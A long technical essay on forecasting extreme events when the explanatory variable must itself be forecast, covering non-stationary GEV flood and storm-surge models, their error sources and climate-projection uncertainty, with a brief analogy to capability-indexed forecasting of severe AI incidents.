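# Forecasting extreme events when the explanatory variable must itself be forecast: floods under climate change and severe AI incidents under rising capability

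## Why a forecast of extremes can depend on another forecast

Extreme-value analysis is the branch of statistics that estimates the chance of rare, large events from a record of mostly ordinary ones. Engineers use it to decide how high to build levees and how large to make dam spillways. The classical form assumes that the future will resemble the record. When a driver such as a warming climate breaks that assumption, an analyst can tie the odds of an extreme event to the driver, but must then forecast the driver as well. This problem is best known from river floods, and it arises in the same form for severe AI incidents.

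Suppose an engineer must size a levee to protect a town in 2070, and the river has 50 years of flow measurements. That is a typical record length. *Modelling non-stationary flood frequency in England and Wales using physical covariates* (Faulkner, Longfield and colleagues, 2022) used 375 river gauges with records of 27 to 134 years and a median of 48. The engineer wants the flow that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any one year. Even if the odds never changed, there would be about a 60% chance that her 50 years contain no flood of that size. She has to estimate that flow from smaller floods.

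### Yearly maxima and the 100-year flood

From each year she keeps only the largest flow, so decades of daily readings shrink to 50 numbers, the yearly maxima. To these she fits the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution. The choice has a mathematical reason: if the maxima of longer and longer blocks of independent observations settle, after rescaling, towards any distribution at all, that distribution belongs to the GEV family. Its formula is

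$$F(z)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

where $F(z)$ is the probability that the year's largest flow does not exceed $z$. The formula applies where the square bracket is positive. The location parameter $\mu$ sets where the yearly maxima centre, and the scale parameter $\sigma$ sets how widely they spread. The shape parameter $\xi$ governs the upper tail. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail, in which floods far beyond anything on record keep an appreciable probability; a $\xi$ of zero (the limit of the formula) gives a light tail; a negative $\xi$ puts a ceiling on the possible flow.

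The exceedance probability of a flow $z$ is the probability that the yearly maximum exceeds it, $1-F(z)$. Conversely, the return level $z_p$ is the flow that the yearly maximum exceeds with a given probability $p$.

$$z_p=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(-\ln(1-p)\right)^{-\xi}-1\right]$$

With $p=0.01$, this is called the "100-year flood", a misleading name because such a flood can happen two years in a row. If the yearly chance stays at 1%, the chance of at least one such flood over 50 years is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 40%.

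The shape parameter has little effect on the median yearly flood but a large effect on rare floods. In an invented example with a location of 100 cubic metres per second and a scale of 30, the flood exceeded in half of all years is 111 whether the shape is −0.1, 0.1 or 0.2, but the 100-year flood is 211, 275 or 326 respectively. Fifty yearly maxima are enough to estimate the median flood reasonably well, but they give little help in choosing among the three 100-year floods. Condon, Gangopadhyay and Pruitt (2015), in *Climate change and non-stationary flood risk for the upper Truckee River basin*, call the shape the most difficult of the three parameters to estimate, and they follow the usual practice of treating it as a constant.

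### Letting the distribution move

So far all three parameters have been constant, so a flood of a given size is as likely in 1975 as in 2070. Hydrologists call this stationarity. *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) describes it as the idea that natural systems fluctuate "within an unchanging envelope of variability". Warming undermines this assumption because warmer air holds more water, more precipitation falls as rain instead of snow, snow melts sooner, and soils dry faster between storms. Paving over a river basin undermines it too.

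A non-stationary extreme-value model lets the parameters depend on a covariate, which the Environment Agency's *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation* explains as an observed variable that helps to predict the variable of main interest. Write $x$ for the covariate, say the year's rainfall over the basin. The model that Faulkner and colleagues fitted then takes, for a single covariate, the form

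$$\mu(x)=m_0+m_1x,\qquad \ln\sigma(x)=s_0+s_1x,\qquad \xi\ \text{constant}.$$

The logarithm keeps the scale positive for any value of $x$. The link coefficients $m_1$ and $s_1$ are the changes in the location and the log of the scale for each unit increase in the covariate. This model has five parameters to estimate from the same 50 floods, two more than the stationary model.

In the same example, if rainfall is measured in standard deviations from its average, with $m_1=20$, $s_1=0.1$ and the shape still 0.1, the flow with a 1% chance of exceedance in an average year is 275, as before. It is 239 in a year one standard deviation drier and 314 in a year one standard deviation wetter. Each of these is a conditional estimate, a return level for one stated value of the covariate. As Faulkner and colleagues point out, the flow with a 1% chance given 1,200 mm of rain describes a hypothetical river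 that gets 1,200 mm every year. A real levee faces different rainfall each year, so hydrologists also compute an integrated estimate, which averages the exceedance probabilities over the values the covariate may take.

The chance of a flood within the levee's lifetime changes form as well. With a yearly exceedance probability $p_t$ that differs from year to year, the chance of at least one exceedance in $n$ years is

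$$R=1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-p_t).$$

If the yearly chance rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 50 years, $R$ is about 53%, compared with 40% for a constant 1%. When the yearly chance changes, $R$ depends on the dates of the period as well as its length.

### Why rainfall and not the calendar

The most common covariate in flood studies is the calendar year, which is convenient because its future values are known. But the year is only a proxy for whatever is really changing, and a straight line that rises from 1975 to 2025 will keep rising to 2070 whether emissions increase or fall. Faulkner and colleagues think it hard to justify using a model with time as its only covariate to predict future trends.

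A physical covariate such as rainfall affects floods directly. It also explains much of the variation from year to year, which makes any remaining trend easier to see. Using English and Welsh data, Faulkner and colleagues compared 88 candidate models at each gauge by a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A model with a physical covariate scored best at 97% of gauges, compared with 1% for a model with time alone. Annual rainfall was the most common choice, entering the location parameter at 65% of gauges.

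For 2070, the most important reason to base a flood forecast on a climate forecast is that climate models reproduce broad quantities, such as annual rainfall or mean temperature, more accurately than the intensity of a short local downpour. A flood model driven by broad quantities can therefore use the more accurate climate model outputs as its future inputs. In their review *Nonstationary weather and water extremes*, Slater, Anderson and colleagues (2021) count this as the advantage of climate covariates.

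Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that statistics alone cannot tell a cause from a coincidence. An analyst might choose a covariate whose future is easy to predict but which explains floods no better than the date does. Even a real cause may explain only part of the change in flooding. Analysts estimate the link between annual rainfall and floods by comparing wet and dry years in the past. Climate change will also alter storm tracks, the intensity of rain within a storm and how fast soils dry, so a river could flood more often while its annual rainfall stayed the same. Feeding projected rainfall into the model is sound only if annual rainfall accounts for all of the change in flooding.

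The engineer can look up $x$ in the rainfall records for every past year, but for 2070 she has to forecast it. The calendar year, which $x$ replaced, was the one covariate whose future value needed no forecast.

### Variation and ignorance

We do not know the rainfall in 2070 for two reasons. Rainfall varies from year to year, so even someone who knew the climate of the 2070s perfectly could give only a distribution for any single year. The engineer also does not know the average rainfall of that climate, which will be one particular number. The flood model has the same two kinds of uncertainty. The largest flood varies between years with the same rainfall, and a short record leaves her unsure of the best value of the link coefficient $m_1$. More data or better models can reduce her ignorance of the average rainfall and $m_1$, but not the year-to-year variation in the weather.

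A levee's owner should expect different outcomes depending on whether the yearly chance of overtopping varies at random or is fixed but unknown. If dry years with a 0.5% chance and wet years with a 1.5% chance come up at random in equal numbers, the chance of at least one overtopping in 50 years is about 40%. If the yearly chance is instead the same every year, but the engineer cannot tell whether it is 0.5% or 1.5%, the 50-year chance is either 22% or 53%. The average of those two is close to 40%, but a levee with the higher yearly chance has it for all 50 years, and an engineer who has guessed wrong for one levee has probably guessed wrong for every levee on the river.

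Error in the tail model's fitted numbers is called parameter uncertainty, and it comes entirely from ignorance. Covariate uncertainty, the error in the forecast of the covariate, comes from both ignorance and chance. A rainfall forecast, for example, can be wrong because the climate fluctuates naturally or because the forecaster misjudged how the climate will respond to greenhouse gases.

### From emissions to a levee

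A value of $x$ for 2070 comes from a climate model, a computer program that solves equations for the physical processes of the atmosphere, oceans and land on a grid of cells covering the globe. One of its inputs is the future amount of greenhouse gas in the air, which depends on what people decide to burn. Modellers therefore assume a path for emissions, called an emission scenario, and usually attach no probability to it. They run several models, or one model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the resulting set of projections is called an ensemble. Projections differ between models because knowledge of the climate system is incomplete, and between runs of a single model under a single scenario because of internal variability, the climate's natural fluctuations.

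Condon and colleagues carried the calculation from one end to the other for the Truckee River, which flows from the Sierra Nevada through Reno, Nevada. Their chain had these links:

1. Four scenarios set the future concentrations of greenhouse gases.
2. Thirty-seven climate models turned the scenarios into 234 projections of monthly rainfall and temperature up to 2099, on grids with cells roughly 65 to 250 km across.
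3. The analysts compared each model's simulated 1950–1999 with the observed weather, corrected the systematic differences, and transferred the result to a grid of about 12 km. They had little choice: the basin above Reno covers 2,763 square kilometres, less than a single cell of even the finest of the original grids.
4. Monthly rainfall and temperature over the basin entered a GEV model as covariates. The link coefficients came from 1950–1999, and every future month from November to April received its own distribution under each of the 234 projections.
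5. From those distributions the analysts computed exceedance probabilities, and from these the chance of a given flood within a stated span of years.

Projected flood risk at their two gauges was 10–20% higher in 2000–2050 than in 1950–1999, and 30–50% higher in 2050–2099. Step 4 also relied on another model. Dams upstream distort the measured flows, so Condon and colleagues fitted the GEV to floods that a hydrological model had simulated from historical weather. An error at any step carries into the steps after it.

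A single run of a river model on 30 years of projected climate contains too few floods to estimate the 100-year flood reliably. As Sergiy Vorogushyn explains in *Doing flood frequency hydrology in a non-stationary climate*, an article for the European Geosciences Union, such a run is no more informative than a 30-year river record. He suggests using a statistical weather generator, which produces thousands of years of artificial weather consistent with the projected climate but also depends on a forecast of large-scale conditions.

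Researchers disagree about whether all this improves on the old method. Milly and colleagues wrote in 2008 that stationarity was dead and should no longer be the default assumption in water planning. Critics replied that the extra terms add uncertainty, and Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) argued in *Stationarity is undead* for keeping stationary models wherever the form of the change is in doubt. In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) conceded that added parameters make estimates more variable, but asked whether planners should ignore the uncertainty from climate change just because it is hard to quantify.

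### The same problem in AI

An analyst estimating the chance of a severe AI incident several years from now faces roughly the same problem as the engineer. The record is short, and it comes from systems less capable than those whose incidents she wants to predict. She can build a capability-indexed tail model, in which the frequency or severity of incidents depends on a measure of capability, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Capability is then the explanatory variable, as rainfall is for floods. Evaluators can measure it for existing systems, but someone has to forecast it for future ones.

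In the AI case, the counterpart to emissions is a set of decisions about how much to spend on computing power and whether to slow development down. No physical equations turn a path of spending into a level of capability the way a climate model turns emissions into warming, so forecasters extend past trends or ask experts. They also have to estimate the link coefficient from a handful of years of incidents.

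## Fitting the tail model and measuring its own error

Even if the engineer knew exactly how much rain would fall on her basin in the 2070s, her estimate of the 100-year flood would still be uncertain. She has to estimate the tail model's parameters from 50 floods, which creates parameter uncertainty. She is also unsure which parameters should vary and which covariate they should follow, which is structural uncertainty. She needs to know the size of both before she can judge whether covariate uncertainty is large or small.

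### Fitting the parameters

For any trial set of parameter values, the GEV formula gives a probability density for each flood on record, given that year's rainfall. The product of these densities is the likelihood of the whole record:

$$L(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f\left(z_i;\ \mu(x_i),\ \sigma(x_i),\ \xi\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the full list of parameters, $f$ is the derivative of $F$, $z_i$ is the largest flow in year $i$ and $x_i$ is that year's rainfall. Maximum-likelihood fitting finds the $\theta$ that maximizes $L$. A Bayesian analyst multiplies $L$ by a prior distribution, which describes the parameter values she found plausible before seeing the record, and keeps the full resulting distribution instead of a single $\theta$.

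Multiplying the densities assumes that floods in different years are independent given the covariate. Serinaldi, Lombardo and Kilsby (2025), in *Non-asymptotic distributions of water extremes*, point out that water records hardly ever behave like independent draws from a single distribution. If big floods cluster in runs of years, 50 floods carry less information than 50 independent ones, and the usual formulas give an error range that is too narrow.

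Yearly maxima also waste data, because a year with three great floods contributes only one. Many studies of coastal flooding instead keep every event above a high threshold. A Poisson process with rate $\lambda$ describes how often events cross the threshold, and the generalised Pareto distribution describes how far they exceed it. The Pareto scale and shape parameters work much as they do in the GEV. In a non-stationary version, $\lambda$ can depend on the covariate, as the location does in the GEV.

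### Choosing the form of the model

The engineer first decides which parameters may vary, and usually keeps the shape constant, as Condon and colleagues did. In *Non-stationarities in extreme hourly precipitation over the Piave Basin, northern Italy* (2025), letting the shape vary with distance from the coast improved the fit substantially, but letting it change over time did not, and the 95% confidence interval for the time coefficient included zero.

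The next step is to choose the covariate. Hydrologists studying the Weihe River, a tributary of the Yellow River in China, started with five candidates: annual rainfall, summer rainfall, and the areas of forest, farmland and grassland. They kept annual rainfall and grassland area, dropping forest and farmland because neither was clearly correlated with floods, and summer rainfall because it nearly duplicated annual rainfall.

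A more flexible model always fits the record at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so she also needs a rule for deciding when the improvement is worth the extra parameters. The two usual rules are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ln L_{\max},\qquad \text{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L_{\max}$$

$L_{\max}$ is the highest likelihood the model reaches, $k$ is its number of parameters and $n$ is the number of observations. A lower AIC or BIC is better. With 50 floods, going from the stationary GEV's three parameters to five lowers the AIC only if the larger model makes the observed floods more than 7.4 times as likely, and lowers the BIC only if it makes them more than 50 times as likely. The two criteria can easily disagree on the same river. Both measure the fit to past floods only, so a model that scores well may still predict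 poorly at covariate values outside the observed range.

An analyst who does not want to rely on one model can use Bayesian model averaging. She averages the candidate models' estimates, weighting each by its model's probability given the record.

### From a fit to an error range

There are several ways to get from a fitted model to a range for the 100-year flood.

The delta method is the quickest. The curvature of the log-likelihood around its peak gives the variances and covariances of the fitted parameters, because a sharp peak pins them down and a flat one does not. If $V$ is the matrix of those variances and covariances, and $g$ lists how much the return level changes per unit change in each parameter, then

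$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat z_p)\approx g^{\mathsf T}Vg.$$

The method assumes that errors are small and symmetric. For rare floods the errors are large, and they are asymmetric because the data usually rule out a much lower 100-year flood more firmly than a much higher one. Profile likelihood handles such errors better. The analyst fixes the return level at a series of values, refits the other parameters each time, and keeps the values at which the likelihood is not too far below its maximum. *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) describes software that offers both methods.

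In a parametric bootstrap, the engineer uses her fitted model to simulate, say, 1,000 artificial 50-year records with the same rainfall history. She refits the model to each record and takes the range from the 1,000 resulting return levels. This captures the lopsidedness, but it assumes the fitted model is correct, so it misses errors in the model's form.

Bayesian sampling draws thousands of parameter sets in proportion to their probability given the record and the prior, and a return level is calculated from each. The prior can include information from elsewhere. Wong (2018), in *An integration and assessment of multiple covariates of nonstationary storm surge*, built the priors for a tide gauge at Norfolk, Virginia, from fits to that gauge and 27 others with long records. Such priors help most with estimating the shape parameter, provided the other gauges are comparable.

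### Why error in the shape dominates for rare floods

When the shape is close to zero, the return level is approximately

$$z_p\approx\mu+\sigma\left(\ell+\tfrac{1}{2}\xi\ell^2\right),\qquad \ell=-\ln\left(-\ln(1-p)\right).$$

For rare events $\ell$ is close to the logarithm of the return period, $\ln(1/p)$. An error in the location shifts every return level by the same amount, while the effect of an error in the scale grows with $\ell$ and that of an error in the shape grows with $\ell^2$. The value of $\ell^2/2$ is 0.07 for the flood exceeded in half of all years, 10.6 for the 100-year flood and 23.9 for the 1,000-year flood.

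In the invented example from the previous section, with a location of 100 cubic metres per second, a scale of 30 and a shape of 0.1, the delta method gives these standard errors after 50 years: 4.8 for the location, 3.6 for the scale and 0.11 for the shape. The median flood is then 111 with a standard error of about 5. The 100-year flood is 275 with a standard error of 47. Taken separately, the location would contribute 4.8 to that 47, the scale 21 and the shape 46. (They do not simply add up, because errors in the three are correlated.)

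Standard errors shrink with the square root of the record length, so 100 years of data would still leave a standard error of about 33. Wong, Klufas and colleagues (2017), in *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard*, refitted storm-surge models to records of different lengths from Norfolk and from Delfzijl in the Netherlands. They found that estimates of the 100-year level needed about 70 years of data to stabilize. When they split Delfzijl's 137 years into 11 overlapping 30-year blocks and fitted a stationary model to each, the median estimate ranged from 412 to 490 cm. They took this as a reason to try non-stationary models. The range is weak evidence of non-stationarity by itself, because the 5–95% range within a single block was between 146 and 285 cm wide. Sampling error could produce a 78 cm spread of medians even if the distribution of surges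 had not changed.

In *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model*, researchers fitted the GEV to yearly maxima from a simulated atmosphere, then repeated the fit with fewer and fewer maxima. In one case, a fit to 50 maxima wrongly implied that the energy had no upper limit. They caution against using $n$ yearly maxima to estimate return levels for periods longer than $n$ years, though flood engineers routinely do this.

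### Extrapolating along the covariate

Adding a covariate brings a second kind of extrapolation. To see its size, write the location in terms of distance from the average past covariate, $\bar x$:

$$\mu(x)=a+m_1(x-\bar x)$$

Here $a$ is the location in a year of average rainfall. Suppose for now that the scale and shape are constant. With the covariate centred like this, errors in $m_1$ are uncorrelated with errors in the other parameters in large samples, so the variances add. At a future value $x_f$,

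$$\operatorname{Var}\left[\hat z_p(x_f)\right]\approx\operatorname{Var}\left[\hat z_p(\bar x)\right]+(x_f-\bar x)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat m_1).$$

The second term is zero when $x_f = \bar x$ and grows with the square of the distance between them. $\operatorname{Var}(\hat m_1)$ is roughly proportional to $\sigma^2/(n s_x^2)$, where $s_x$ is the standard deviation of the covariate over the record. The link coefficient is therefore poorly determined if the covariate hardly moved in the past, and the second term depends on how many past standard deviations separate $x_f$ from $\bar x$.

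In the example, the link coefficient $m_1$ is 20 with a standard error of 4, so it contributes a standard error of 12 when rainfall is three standard deviations above average. This raises the standard error of the 100-year flood only from 47 to 49, so the extrapolation hardly matters there. For the median flood, whose standard error was about 5, the extrapolation contributes the larger part of the error.

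The result changes if the scale also varies, because its link coefficient acts on the whole gap between the location and the 100-year flood, which is nearly six times the scale. If the true coefficient $s_1$ is close to zero, the two link coefficients together contribute about 23 for every standard deviation of distance. At two standard deviations, they add as much error as the rest of the model combined.

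Rainfall in the 2070s may well fall within the range of past wet and dry years, but global temperature will be outside its past range, so a model that uses temperature as a covariate relies much more heavily on this term than one that uses rainfall.

### Storm surges at Norfolk, Virginia

Wong's Norfolk analysis puts the choice of covariate and the choice of varying parameters side by side. He had 86 years of tide-gauge data, from 1928 to 2013, with a moving one-year average removed. His figures therefore describe storm surges on top of the mean sea level, and a planner has to add sea-level rise separately. He used the threshold method with four structures:

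1. Nothing varies.
2. The rate of threshold crossings varies.
3. The rate and the scale vary.
4. The rate, the scale and the shape all vary.

Each of the three varying structures could vary with time, global temperature, global sea level, or the winter North Atlantic Oscillation index, which measures the pressure pattern that steers winter storms across the Atlantic. This gave 12 non-stationary models and one stationary model. Wong weighted all 13 by Bayesian model averaging and estimated the surge with a 1% yearly chance in 2065. In the table, each single-covariate median comes from averaging that covariate's three models with the stationary one, and each weight is the total for those three models in the average of all 13.

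| Covariate | Weight among the 13 models | Median 100-year surge in 2065 | Width of range against the stationary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (stationary) | 22.8% | 2.13 m | – |
| Time | 21.0% | 2.21 m | Narrower |
| North Atlantic Oscillation | 18.8% | 2.17 m | Narrower |
| Global temperature | 18.7% | 2.29 m | Wider |
| Global sea level | 18.7% | 2.37 m | Wider |

Averaging all 13 models gave a median of 2.36 m, 23 cm above the stationary model. The 95th percentile rose more, from 2.58 to 3.07 m.

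Wong attributes the wider ranges for temperature and sea level to their larger projected changes, as one would expect from the extrapolation term. The structure with a varying shape had the widest range under every covariate. In his averaged results, the error grows quickly with rarity. The 5–95% range was 1.24 to 1.35 m for the 2-year surge, 2.14 to 3.07 m for the 100-year surge, and 2.82 to 8.12 m for the 1,000-year surge.

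The narrower ranges for time and the Oscillation may come partly from the averaging method. Each averaged estimate is a weighted mean of return levels drawn from the models, and if the draws are independent, their errors partly cancel. For one covariate, the four structures had weights of about 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%. With those weights, the average of four independent draws of equal spread has 62% of the spread of a single draw.

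Wong reads the 77% weight on non-stationary models as a sign that planners should take changing surges into account. But all 13 models started with equal weight, so the 12 non-stationary ones began with a combined 92%. Fitting the models to the data raised the stationary model's weight from 7.7% to 23%, though this is not enough to dismiss the others. The four covariates have similar weights even after 86 years of data, so it is still unclear which one to use, and the medians they produce differ by 20 cm.

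### Other gauges, other answers

Wong, Torline and Zhang (2020), in *Evidence for increasing frequency of extreme coastal sea levels*, repeated the comparison at 36 tide gauges on the US East and Gulf Coasts, with both the GEV and the threshold method. Global temperature was the best covariate at many Gulf Coast gauges, while sea level and the North Atlantic Oscillation mattered more in New England. Among the GEV models, those with a varying scale and constant location fitted better than those with a varying location and constant scale. On English and Welsh rivers, rainfall most often entered through the location, so the choice of which parameter to vary may not carry over from one kind of flood to another.

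The choice of criterion mattered at least as much. With no penalty for extra parameters, a non-stationary model came out best at all 36 gauges, while the stationary model came out best at all of them under the BIC. The team based its main results on a third score, which adds the prior to the likelihood, and under that score the stationary model was not chosen with any covariate. This score is a doubtful way to compare models of different sizes, because each extra parameter adds a prior density whose value depends on the parameter's units. That density can be greater than one, in which case the prior term favors the larger model.

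Sometimes the criteria hardly distinguish the models. At the Chesapeake Bay Bridge Tunnel, the AIC of the GEV models ranged only from 549.79 to 550.42. Models that fit the past about equally well can still give very different forecasts. For Boston, the best-fitting model put the 50-year storm tide (surge plus tide) in 2050 at about 3.1 m, and the gap between the lowest and highest of 13 models was 4.4 m. At Key West, the estimate was 0.95 m and the gap was 0.92 m. The largest difference among 13 models is an extreme measure of spread, as the team acknowledges, but it still shows that a good fit to the record does little to constrain the forecast.

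Shorter records more often led to models with more varying parameters, the opposite of what the team expected. They think longer records help rule out badly constrained models, especially those with a varying shape. If the best-fitting model at a gauge with 30 years of data is complicated, the cause may therefore be the short record rather than real complexity in the sea.

### Which parameter matters most on the Weihe River

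The hydrologists who screened covariates for the Weihe also measured how sensitive the design flood is to each parameter. They had 60 yearly maxima, from 1956 to 2015. In their best non-stationary GEV, the location depended on annual rainfall and grassland area, the log of the scale depended on grassland area alone, and the shape was constant. They used projections of rainfall and land use under several emission scenarios to calculate the 100-year design flood for a structure meant to last from 2000 to 2100.

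Their index is

$$\phi_i=\frac{d\left(\text{standard deviation of the flood}\,/\,\text{mean flood}\right)}{d\left(\text{standard deviation of parameter }i\,/\,\text{its fitted standard deviation}\right)}.$$

They varied one parameter and held the others at their means. An index of 1 means that increasing the parameter's error by a tenth of the parameter's fitted value increases the error in the flood by a tenth of the flood's size. They called values up to 0.5 low and values above 1 severe. They calculated the index for a very small parameter error and for the actual error given the Weihe record.

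| Model and its most influential parameter | Index, very small error | Index, actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary: shape | 0.347 | 0.698 |
| Non-stationary, low emissions (SSP126): link from grassland to scale | 0.247 | 1.289 |
| Non-stationary, high emissions (SSP585): link from grassland to scale | 0.242 | 1.470 |

In the stationary model the shape parameter mattered most, as the algebra above predicts. In the non-stationary model its index fell below 0.2, and the link coefficient of the scale mattered most. The jump between the two columns probably occurs because the scale is an exponential function of the covariate. A small error in the coefficient has a roughly proportional effect, but a larger error has a more than proportional effect when future grassland area is far from its past average. Changing the emission scenario made much less difference than changing the model.

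Varying all the parameters together gave the same result. The non-stationary model was less sensitive than the stationary one when parameter errors were below about 0.6 of their actual size and more sensitive above that, so its error range was wider at their actual size. At this gauge it fitted the past better, with floods during the decline after 1990 spread evenly across its predicted range, but its 100-year design flood differed from the stationary model's by less than 5% under every scenario.

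### When the simpler model is the safer one

In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby reach a similar conclusion from three rivers that earlier publications had used as illustrations: Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North, and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey. They add confidence intervals to the single best estimates. A non-stationary model assumes that its form will hold for the whole design life, so they want it to rest on a well-defined physical mechanism, established with evidence beyond the record at one site. When analysts choose the form by fit alone, the choice adds uncertainty, and the forecast may be no more accurate than a stationary one. In such cases they prefer a stationary model with a wider error range to allow for natural runs of wet and dry years.

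In *Risks from dismissing stationarity* (2014), Koutsoyiannis warned that deterministic projections come with an "illusion of decreased uncertainty". In a covariate model, rainfall explains part of the past variation in floods, so the spread at any one rainfall is smaller than the total spread. An analyst who inserts a single projected rainfall for 2070 will report that smaller spread as the total uncertainty, even though the projection is itself uncertain. Wong's Norfolk estimates are open to this objection because he used one projected path for each covariate, and he notes that the temperature and sea-level paths leave out sizable uncertainties. In *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (2015), Koutsoyiannis and Montanari argue that an analyst may call a process non-stationary only if she can predict the change in deterministic terms.

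Milly and colleagues reply that stationarity should not be judged from the record alone. Long-lived natural fluctuations make it very hard to reject stationarity from observations, even when physics gives good reason to expect a change that will grow over a structure's lifetime. The risk is then a type II error, failing to detect a trend that exists. They want trend estimates to draw on climate theory, models and expert opinion as well as gauge records.

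A stationary model has an error of its own if the driver moves, and the formula for extrapolation allows a rough comparison. Suppose that the stationary model is right for average past rainfall. At $x_f$ it misses by $m_1(x_f-\bar x)$, so the expected squared errors are

$$\text{stationary: } V_0+(x_f-\bar x)^2m_1^2,\qquad \text{non-stationary: } V_0+(x_f-\bar x)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat m_1),$$

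where $V_0$ is the variance that both models share. The distance multiplies both terms equally, so the covariate reduces the error whenever the true $m_1$ is larger than its standard error. In the engineer's case, 20 against 4, it clearly does. If the true coefficient were 6, a conventional 5% significance test would miss it about two times in three, and yet leaving it out would still make the forecast worse.

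This comparison assumes that the link estimated from past years still holds in 2070, which Serinaldi and Kilsby doubt. It also treats $x_f$ as known, although the engineer will have only a range of climate projections for it.

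## Turning climate projections into a distribution for the covariate

The engineer has dozens of simulated rainfall series that run to the 2070s, and she needs one distribution. Most such series come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). In each round of CMIP, modelling centres around the world run the same experiments with the same inputs so that researchers can compare the results (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*). Most published projections come from the fifth and sixth rounds, CMIP5 and CMIP6, and the seventh is under way.

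She starts by assuming a single path of emissions. For model $m$, run $r$ and year $t$, write the simulated rainfall as

$$x_{m,r}(t)=f_m(t)+\varepsilon_{m,r}(t).$$

The forced response $f_m(t)$ is the slow change in the model's climate caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. The remainder $\varepsilon_{m,r}(t)$ is internal variability. She needs to know how much $f_m$ differs between models and how large $\varepsilon$ is, but she can't yet compare the raw output with her rain gauge measurements.

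### From raw output to basin rainfall

The number of runs per model depends largely on each centre's resources. *CMIP6 GCM ensemble members versus global surface temperatures* (Scafetta, 2022) used 688 runs from 38 models. *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) studied seven models in depth, with between 16 and 100 runs each. Pooling all 281 runs from these seven models would give one model 36% of the total and another 6%, for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. A common remedy is to take one run per model, which weights models equally but gives little information about $\varepsilon$.

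The next step is to correct the climate model's bias. Suppose a model gives the basin an average of 800 mm a year over the past 50 years, when the gauges recorded 1,000 mm, and projects 880 mm for the 2070s. Adding back the missing 200 mm gives 1,080 mm. Multiplying by 1,000/800 gives 1,100 mm. A third method, quantile mapping, replaces each simulated value with the observed value that has the same rank in the historical distribution. If the model's rainfall also varies only half as much from year to year as real rainfall does, quantile mapping doubles every departure from the average, including the long-term increase, and gives about 1,160 mm. The projected increase is therefore 80, 100 or 160 mm, depending on the method. All three methods match the historical average exactly, so we cannot use that average to choose between them. All three also assume that the model will be wrong in the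 2070s in the same way as it was in the past.

Some of the apparent bias in a climate model is due to chance variation from year to year. If yearly rainfall has a standard deviation of 120 mm and the years are independent, a 50-year average has a standard error of 17 mm, and the difference between a simulated and an observed average has a standard error of 24 mm. Correcting for a difference of that size may make the projection less accurate. Many runs of the same model can average out the sampling error in the simulated average, but the error in the observed average remains because there is only one observed history.

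The grid cells of a global model are often larger than the basin, so she also has to downscale. She can run a finer regional model inside the global one, which brings its own biases, or use a statistical relation between large-scale conditions and local weather, which works only if the relation still holds as the climate warms. The weather generator that Vorogushyn describes for the EGU is statistical, and he says that its robustness still needs thorough evaluation. *New climate models are zooming in on regional risks* (Cassauwers, 2026) reports that finer global models would reduce the need for such methods. Downscaling matters less for a year's rainfall over a whole basin than for an hour's rainfall over a town, and not at all for global temperature.

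Analysts often apply one correction method and one downscaling method to every run. An error in either then shifts the whole ensemble without widening it. The engineer would have to repeat the calculation with several methods to see how large these errors might be.

### Separating the long-term shift from natural fluctuations

A single model run gives no direct way to separate the forced response from internal variability. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, fitted a fourth-order polynomial to each run from 1950 to 2099, taking the curve as the forced response and the scatter around it as internal variability. Natural fluctuations lasting several decades also bend the curve, so this method wrongly counts them as a response to emissions.

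Lehner and colleagues instead used climate models that modelling centres had each run many times. Averaging $n$ runs of a model leaves $1/n$ of the internal variance in the estimate of $f_m$. With 16 runs per model, the variance between model averages exceeds the true variance between models by only a sixteenth of the internal variance.

They also used these ensembles to measure the error of curve fitting. They treated each run of one model as if it came from a different model, so the true spread between "models" was zero and any spread among the fitted curves came from the method. This false spread peaked at about 10% of total uncertainty for global temperature, around 2020, and at about 25% for global rainfall. For ten-year average temperature over the British Isles, it reached between 10% and 50%, depending on which model they used.

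This confusion is a serious problem for a flood engineer. It leaves the total spread of rainfall roughly unchanged but treats some of the random year-to-year variation as uncertainty about the basin's climate, which would last for the levee's whole lifetime.

### Partitioning the uncertainty

Hawkins and Sutton divided the total variance of a projection into three parts:

$$T(t)=M(t)+I(t)+S(t).$$

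- $M$ is model spread, the variance of the forced responses of different models under the same emissions.
- $I$ is internal variability, the variance between runs of one model, averaged over the models.
- $S$ is scenario spread, the variance between emission scenarios after averaging the models within each.

Adding the parts assumes that they do not interact. Models tend to differ slightly less under lower emissions, so the assumption is not strictly true, but Lehner and colleagues report that including interaction terms gives similar results.

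The shares are for ten-year average temperature relative to 1995–2014, calculated at each point on the globe and then averaged. The internal share in the table is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Ensemble and decade | Internal variability | Model spread | Scenario spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP5, 2015–2024 | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| CMIP5, 2045–2054 | 9% | 26% | 65% |
| CMIP5, 2085–2094 | 2% | 24% | 74% |
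| CMIP6, 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| CMIP6, 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| CMIP6, 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

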